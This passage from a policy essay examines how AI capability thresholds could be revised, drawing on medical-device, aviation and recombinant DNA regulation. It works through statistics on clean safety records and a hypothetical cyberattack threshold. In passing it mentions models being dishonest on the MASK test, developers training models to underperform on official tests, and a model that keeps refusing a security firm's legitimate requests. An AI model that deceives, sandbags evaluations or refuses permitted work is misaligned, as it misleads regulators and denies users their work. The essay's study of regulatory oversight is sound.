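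Some agencies changed their rules without collecting new evidence, while others, apparently including the highway safety regulator, collected evidence but left their rules alone. Only five programs practiced planned adaptation, which means committing in advance to re-examine a rule and working systematically to have new facts ready for the review. An AI capability threshold would need both the commitment and the fact-gathering. Its designers would also have to settle procedural questions that affected how long it took to move devices between risk classes, such as who can ask for a review and what happens when the regulator misses a deadline.

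### Wording that a test can settle

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) lists three properties of a good capability threshold. Experts should understand what capability level it describes. There should be a reason to think that a model at that level makes the feared harm more likely. And experts who look at the same test results should agree on whether the model has passed the threshold. Experts should settle the definition while designing the test, before there are results to argue about.

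Company thresholds often fall short of this. Anthropic has described one worrying ability as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", which leaves open how much help is significant. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes that wording, recommends tying each threshold to the tests that the company actually runs. Wording can also become vaguer over time. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, compares two versions of a criterion used by the AI company xAI. Under the earlier version, a model was acceptable for deployment if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which was a lenient limit but one that anyone with the test could check. The later version refers to general criteria for acceptable risk, with a margin of safety.

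A margin is still a good idea, because tests can miss abilities that skilled users later find. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests placing the threshold where a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, which leaves room before the increase becomes "severe". Companies often leave out such margins, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), even though the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for them.

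The test and the passing score will need frequent updates, so they shouldn't be in a statute. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Lawmakers would have needed a new bill to change the $100 million threshold, while an agency could have updated its own definition much faster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends thresholds that officials can readily update.

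Winter and Bullock accept that agencies answer to voters less directly than legislatures do, and would limit what an agency may change. American medical device law already divides the work this way. Congress wrote the criteria for each class, and the FDA applies them to device types. For AI, the legislature could describe the harm and the capability it fears, and an agency could choose the test.

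### What starts a review

Many older Class III medical devices went decades without a regulatory decision, partly because their makers benefited from the delay and few others pressed for a decision. An AI threshold should therefore have several ways to start a review.

The simplest way to revise a capability threshold is to review it on a fixed schedule, such as once or twice a year. But Erben and colleagues warn that companies could time their development around predictable reviews of the compute threshold, or reveal information selectively to influence them. The regulator would also need an emergency procedure for anything important that happened between reviews. Erben and colleagues lean toward continuous assessment by a permanent body instead, although companies could try to influence that too.

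Lawmakers can also write the response in advance. A proposal in the JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's technology law journal, would have them pass laws that branch like a decision tree, so that different rules take effect depending on what AI turns out to do. That way, nobody has to start a review, but lawmakers have to guess which developments will matter. The AI Act's first draft, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by intended use, and lawmakers had to add separate rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

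Accidents and near misses can reveal problems that nobody anticipated. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and studies near misses. McCray and colleagues report that it has made well over 10,000 safety recommendations across all forms of transport, and that the responsible authorities have adopted more than 80% of them. An AI near miss might be an attack that failed only because the attacker made a mistake.

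Outsiders should also be able to petition, as they can for many device types, and the regulator should have to answer by a set date. To avoid running expensive tests for every request, the regulator could screen models first. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes reserving the most rigorous tests for models that pass a first capability threshold or will be used in high-risk areas. The screening should cover harmful tendencies as well as general ability, since a model that trails the leading models overall may still be good at helping with cyberattacks.

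### What counts as evidence

The FDA rejected the absence of harm reports as proof that contact lenses were safe. It accepted a similar argument for image analyzers, but only as a reason not to add a requirement. AI regulators will also have to decide how much weight to give an absence of harm reports, and commentators disagree about how much proof regulators should need before acting at all.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. It recommends that the first AI rules be designed to produce evidence. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that lawmakers are much more likely to act too early than too late, and that early mistakes last because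 businesses adjust to them. It recommends relying mainly on courts, where lawsuits bring out facts about real failures.

Lawsuits may work well for common injuries, but they start after the harm, which is too late for a catastrophe. The two sides disagree less about a duty to test models and report the results, since that is a much lighter burden than a ban on release. But Dickinson and Frazier warn that reports are useless if the government has no one who can evaluate them.

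#### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that people use a model n times and nobody comes to harm. If each use has the same small chance p of causing harm, and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm, which is close to

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100,000 harmless uses, the true rate could still be as high as 0.003%, or one in about 33,000.

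That calculation assumes that the regulator hears about every harm. If people report only a share r of them, the bound becomes

p = 3/(n × r)

With 100,000 uses and a reporting share of 5%, the bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%, which is 20 times higher than if every harmful use were reported. If 60 of those uses had been harmful, there would still be about a 5% chance that nobody reported any of them. A share of 5% isn't especially pessimistic, since the rough estimate for vaginal mesh was that reports covered at most one case in 15. To bring the bound down to one in a million with a 5% reporting share, the regulator would need 60 million uses with no reported harm.

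The regulator also has to exclude uses that weren't attempts to misuse the model, because they provide no evidence about how often misuse succeeds. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 uses were such attempts, the bound for each attempt is 3/(1,000 × 0.05), or 6%.

#### Why strict safeguards hide the answer

A clean record under strict safeguards is even weaker evidence that lighter ones would be enough. Suppose the strict safeguards stop 99% of the harms that would occur under the lighter ones. The 0.06% bound applies only to the 1% that get through, so the bound for the lighter safeguards is 100 times higher, again 6%. The regulator could receive no reports of harm from 100,000 uses, relax the rules, and then see as many as 6,000 harms in the next 100,000 uses. Lighter safeguards might also attract attackers who hadn't bothered to try before.

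*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows how a record without disasters can mislead a developer. In the paper's economic model, a firm is less cautious than its regulator, and the harm from a new technology may be rare but extreme. Each period without a disaster makes the firm slightly more confident, so it keeps expanding even where a regulator with the same information would stop. The paper proposes a hard limit on development or deployment that the regulator raises or lowers as its own evidence changes. Below the limit, the firm can proceed without a tax or penalty.

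Evidence for a move down should therefore come from tests with the safeguards switched off, or from a small trial of lighter ones. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes a similar approach for drugs called adaptive licensing, in which a regulator approves a drug early for a limited group of patients, tracks them through registries and medical records, and then revises the license. The AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under official supervision, and *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) counts these among the ways regulators can learn under the Act. Rules may be uncertain during such a trial, but *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) warns that the uncertainty should be temporary and does not justify vague requirements.

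### Who has to prove what, and by when

Contact lenses moved to a lower risk class after Congress reversed the burden of proof, without any new public study. For AI, who should bear that burden depends on whether a system is being moved to a higher or lower risk tier.

When a model may have crossed the threshold, the developer should have to show that it hasn't, because the developer has the model, the usage records and the staff who know how to get the most out of it. If the margin of error around a test result includes the threshold, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls for more tests to narrow it. The regulator should also count every attempt, because a developer that can repeat a test and submit only its best result will eventually pass by luck. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats this as a problem of incentives under uncertainty and aims for providers that don't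 meet the requirement to choose to stay out of the market.

A petitioner who wants a system moved to a lower tier should have to show that lighter safeguards are enough. But developers hold most of the test results, so an outside petitioner could lose for lack of data, as the lens makers' association did in part because it couldn't use its rivals' data. An AI version of the FDA's six-year rule would need a much shorter period, perhaps one year, because hardly anyone would still be using models tested six years earlier.

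#### When the deadline passes

A deadline works best when missing it has a consequence. The lenses moved to Class II automatically when the FDA missed its deadline, but nothing happened when it missed the deadline for the older Class III devices. American air quality standards fall in between. The Environmental Protection Agency must review them every five years but has often been late, and several reviews began only after lawsuits led to court orders. Still, the reviews have tightened some standards and relaxed others.

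Dickinson and Frazier favor sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless lawmakers renew it based on evidence. This would prevent outdated AI rules from staying in force for decades. But if a threshold meant to prevent grave harm had a sunset clause, its opponents could end it by delaying the review, and a busy regulator might let a good rule lapse by accident.

A different default for each direction would reduce that problem. If the regulator is late deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold, the strict safeguards would stay, which gives the developer a reason to supply evidence quickly. If the regulator is late answering a petition to move a model to a lower tier, the petitioner would automatically get a small supervised trial of the lighter safeguards. This would give the regulator a reason to answer, and a missed deadline could expose only a limited number of people to a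 mistake.

Dickinson and Frazier also suggest sunrise clauses, which delay a rule until the agency is able to enforce it. The European Commission initially proposed a similar delay for the AI Act's high-risk duties until standards were ready, with a final date in case they never were. Without a final date, a government could postpone a rule indefinitely by not hiring anyone to enforce it.

### Separating the facts from the decision

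In all five of the programs that McCray and colleagues identified, the people who assess the evidence are somewhat separate from those who change the rules. The National Transportation Safety Board was once part of the Department of Transportation. In 1974 cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft failed in flight, and critics charged that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had resisted the board's recommendations. Congress made the board independent the following year.

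Separation doesn't guarantee speed, since the FDA took more than four years to act on the mesh panel's advice. For AI, an independent body could determine whether a model passed the test and publish its finding. The regulator would then have to decide by a deadline which duties follow, and give its reasons in writing. If companies continue to judge their own results and rewrite their own thresholds, they should at least publish every revision with the old and new wording side by side, so that outsiders don't have to find the changes themselves.

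Agencies and companies are unlikely to set up such a system without pressure. McCray and colleagues found that no agency had promoted self-correction enthusiastically, and that outsiders, often Congress, had imposed the programs that existed. Those programs also gave researchers a reason to study old rules. Congress paid for a decade of research on airborne fine particles, timed to inform the coming reviews. The standard changed from counting all visible dust and soot to measuring the small particles that do the most damage.

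### Separate lines for moving up and down

With a single threshold, a model near it is likely to switch tiers by chance. Suppose a model belongs in the stricter tier if it completes at least half of 100 test tasks, and its true success rate is 50%. Its score will typically vary by about five points from one test to the next, so two tests in a row will put it in different tiers about half the time.

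Setting a lower threshold for moving down prevents most of these switches. If the model moves up at 50% but can move down only after scoring below 40%, a single retest would move it down by mistake about 2% of the time. Requiring two low scores in a row makes this mistake very rare. Engineers use the same method for machines that choose between options. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) recommends it for robots that keep switching between routes, along with a minimum time before the robot can choose again.

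Frequent switching is expensive because developers have to add and remove safeguards, retrain staff and explain the changes to customers. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) points out that companies need some stability to plan, and that reviews of old rules should weigh the cost of change. Officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone revisit old ones. An agency that keeps reversing itself can also look weak or open to political pressure. When changes are costly, it makes sense to ignore small ones, as *Optimal automation under overdispersed discrete risk* (2025) finds in a model of how much work a firm should automate.

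Erben and colleagues mention mandatory minimum periods between changes to the compute threshold. For a capability threshold, a minimum period should apply only to changes that loosen regulation, since a regulator that finds a serious danger shouldn't have to wait to tighten it.

Because of the gap between the lines, two models that both score 45% could end up in different tiers if one of them once scored 52%. That model's developer could reasonably call this unfair, especially if a rival sells an equally capable product with fewer restrictions. A narrower gap and larger tests would reduce the problem but not remove it.

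#### How developers would respond

Developers will also change their behavior if they know that a rule can change. *Environmental Regulation with Innovation and Learning* models a polluting firm that chooses its equipment before anyone knows how much damage the pollution does. If the regulator will update the rule later, the firm has an incentive to distort its investment to influence the update. Because of this distortion, updating the rule works better than keeping it fixed only when uncertainty about the damage is large.

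AI is closer to the uncertain case, but the warning still applies. A developer might avoid work on cheaper safeguards so that the strict tier looks too expensive, or train a model to do badly on the official test. Secret test tasks and outside testers would make this harder. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive rules as the default for new technologies, but expects some firms to get around them. It advises governments to prevent harm and also prepare to cope with it.

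### One threshold, moved up and then down

A law might put a model in a stricter tier if it can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. An agency could turn this into a test on practice networks that the model hasn't seen, with the model's safeguards switched off. A model would move up unless the 95% confidence interval for its success rate was entirely below 20%. It could move down only if the entire interval was below 10% in two separate tests.

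| When | Networks broken into | 95% margin of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 17 of 100 | 11% to 26% | Strict safeguards apply; more tests |
| One month later | 88 of 400 | 18% to 26% | Model stays in the stricter tier |
| Month 14, after a petition | 24 of 400 | 4% to 9% | Second test required |
| Month 17, by an outside tester | 26 of 400 | 4% to 9% | Limited trial of lighter safeguards |

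In the first test, the model succeeds less than 20% of the time, but the sample is too small to rule out a higher rate. The developer therefore releases the model with strict safeguards, including identity checks for users who want help with security work. The larger test, which includes the first 100 networks, confirms that this caution was reasonable.

A year later, a security company petitions to have the model moved down a tier because it keeps refusing the company's legitimate requests. The model hasn't changed, but network owners have repaired many of the flaws it used to exploit, partly with the help of similar models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that capability thresholds will change for this reason, as the rest of society adapts to AI. The agency builds new practice networks with the defenses that real organizations now have. It models some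 of them on hospitals and small water companies, which often repair flaws late, because testing only on the best-protected networks would make the model look safer than it is.

After two low results, the agency lets 1,000 security companies use the model with lighter safeguards for three months. If each company uses it 100 times, the developer will have records of all 100,000 uses, so the reporting share may be much higher than 5% if someone checks them. Because the threshold is meant to stop criminals rather than these companies, the agency also pays skilled testers to attack the practice networks with the lighter version. If the testers rarely succeed, the agency moves the model to a lower tier for everyone.

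Newer models that still break into 30% of the networks stay in the stricter tier. The older model returns to that tier at once if someone finds a technique that raises its success rate again. All of this depends on the practice networks resembling real ones and differing from each other. If many of the networks share the same flaw, the 400 results aren't independent, and the true margin of error is wider than the table suggests.

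### Where medical devices are a poor guide

Medical devices can stay on sale for decades, and Rogers found signs that moving a device type to a lower risk class was safer once the type was at least 30 years old. Developers replace AI models within months, so a regulator working at the FDA's pace might finish reviewing a model after people had stopped using it. A compute threshold wouldn't solve this, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. AI regulators have to use evidence about one model to judge the next, which is risky for the same reason as judging a new contact lens by an old one.

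AI harms can also spread faster and be harder to trace than injuries from a faulty surgical stapler, which happen one patient at a time and which the surgeon often notices. If someone posts a way around a model's safeguards online, thousands of people can use it the same day, and the victims may never know that an AI model was involved. A clean record is then weak evidence of safety the following week, because the uses are no longer independent and 3/n understates the risk.

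When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can change it for every user at once. But developers can't recall a model once they have released its weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* advises setting thresholds for open models on the assumption that virtually all safeguards are unreliable. Moving a model to a lower tier that allows its weights to be released should therefore require stronger evidence than relaxing the checks on a hosted model, because the regulator can't reverse a release.

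Some critics doubt that regulators should classify individual models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends this objection to thresholds that adjust over time, and proposes regulating the companies that build the most advanced models instead. That would cover dangerous work inside a company before it finished a particular model. It would do less about a small company that copied a dangerous ability cheaply, so a capability threshold would still be useful as a backstop.

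A developer can test a model on 400 practice networks before release and repeat the test for every new version, whereas nobody could ethically implant an untested mesh in 400 women to see how many were injured. The results show what a model can do, but not how many people will try to misuse it. They still give regulators much better evidence than the FDA had when it cleared mesh based on its strength.

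### A faster precedent: recombinant DNA

The United States relaxed its rules for genetic engineering much faster than it relaxed most device classes. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one species into another, and some feared that altered bacteria would escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines that sorted experiments by their presumed danger. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, required specially weakened bacteria for some of the riskier work, and banned a few kinds of experiment.

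The NIH substantially relaxed the guidelines in December 1978, two and a half years after issuing them, and did so again several times in the early 1980s. By then most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions or were exempt.

While the strict rules were in force, scientists had tested whether the research was as dangerous as they feared. Specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Researchers in a high-containment laboratory put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. These findings meant that the NIH didn't have to rely on the absence of accidents, though that was reassuring too.

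The procedure was also quick, because the rules were conditions on research funding that the NIH could revise without a new law, and a standing advisory committee was in place to consider proposals. But private companies were free to ignore the guidelines, and the agency that wrote them also promoted the research. When the health department approved the 1978 revision, it added more members of the public to the committee.

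AI regulators could copy the strict start, the deliberate experiments and the quick procedure. Gathering the evidence would be harder for them, because the biologists were mainly worried about accidents, while AI safeguards also have to stop people who are trying to cause harm. The NIH could also rely on its tests for years, since laboratories kept using the K-12 strain. An AI regulator would have to repeat its tests every few months, on a model that might be much more capable than the last.
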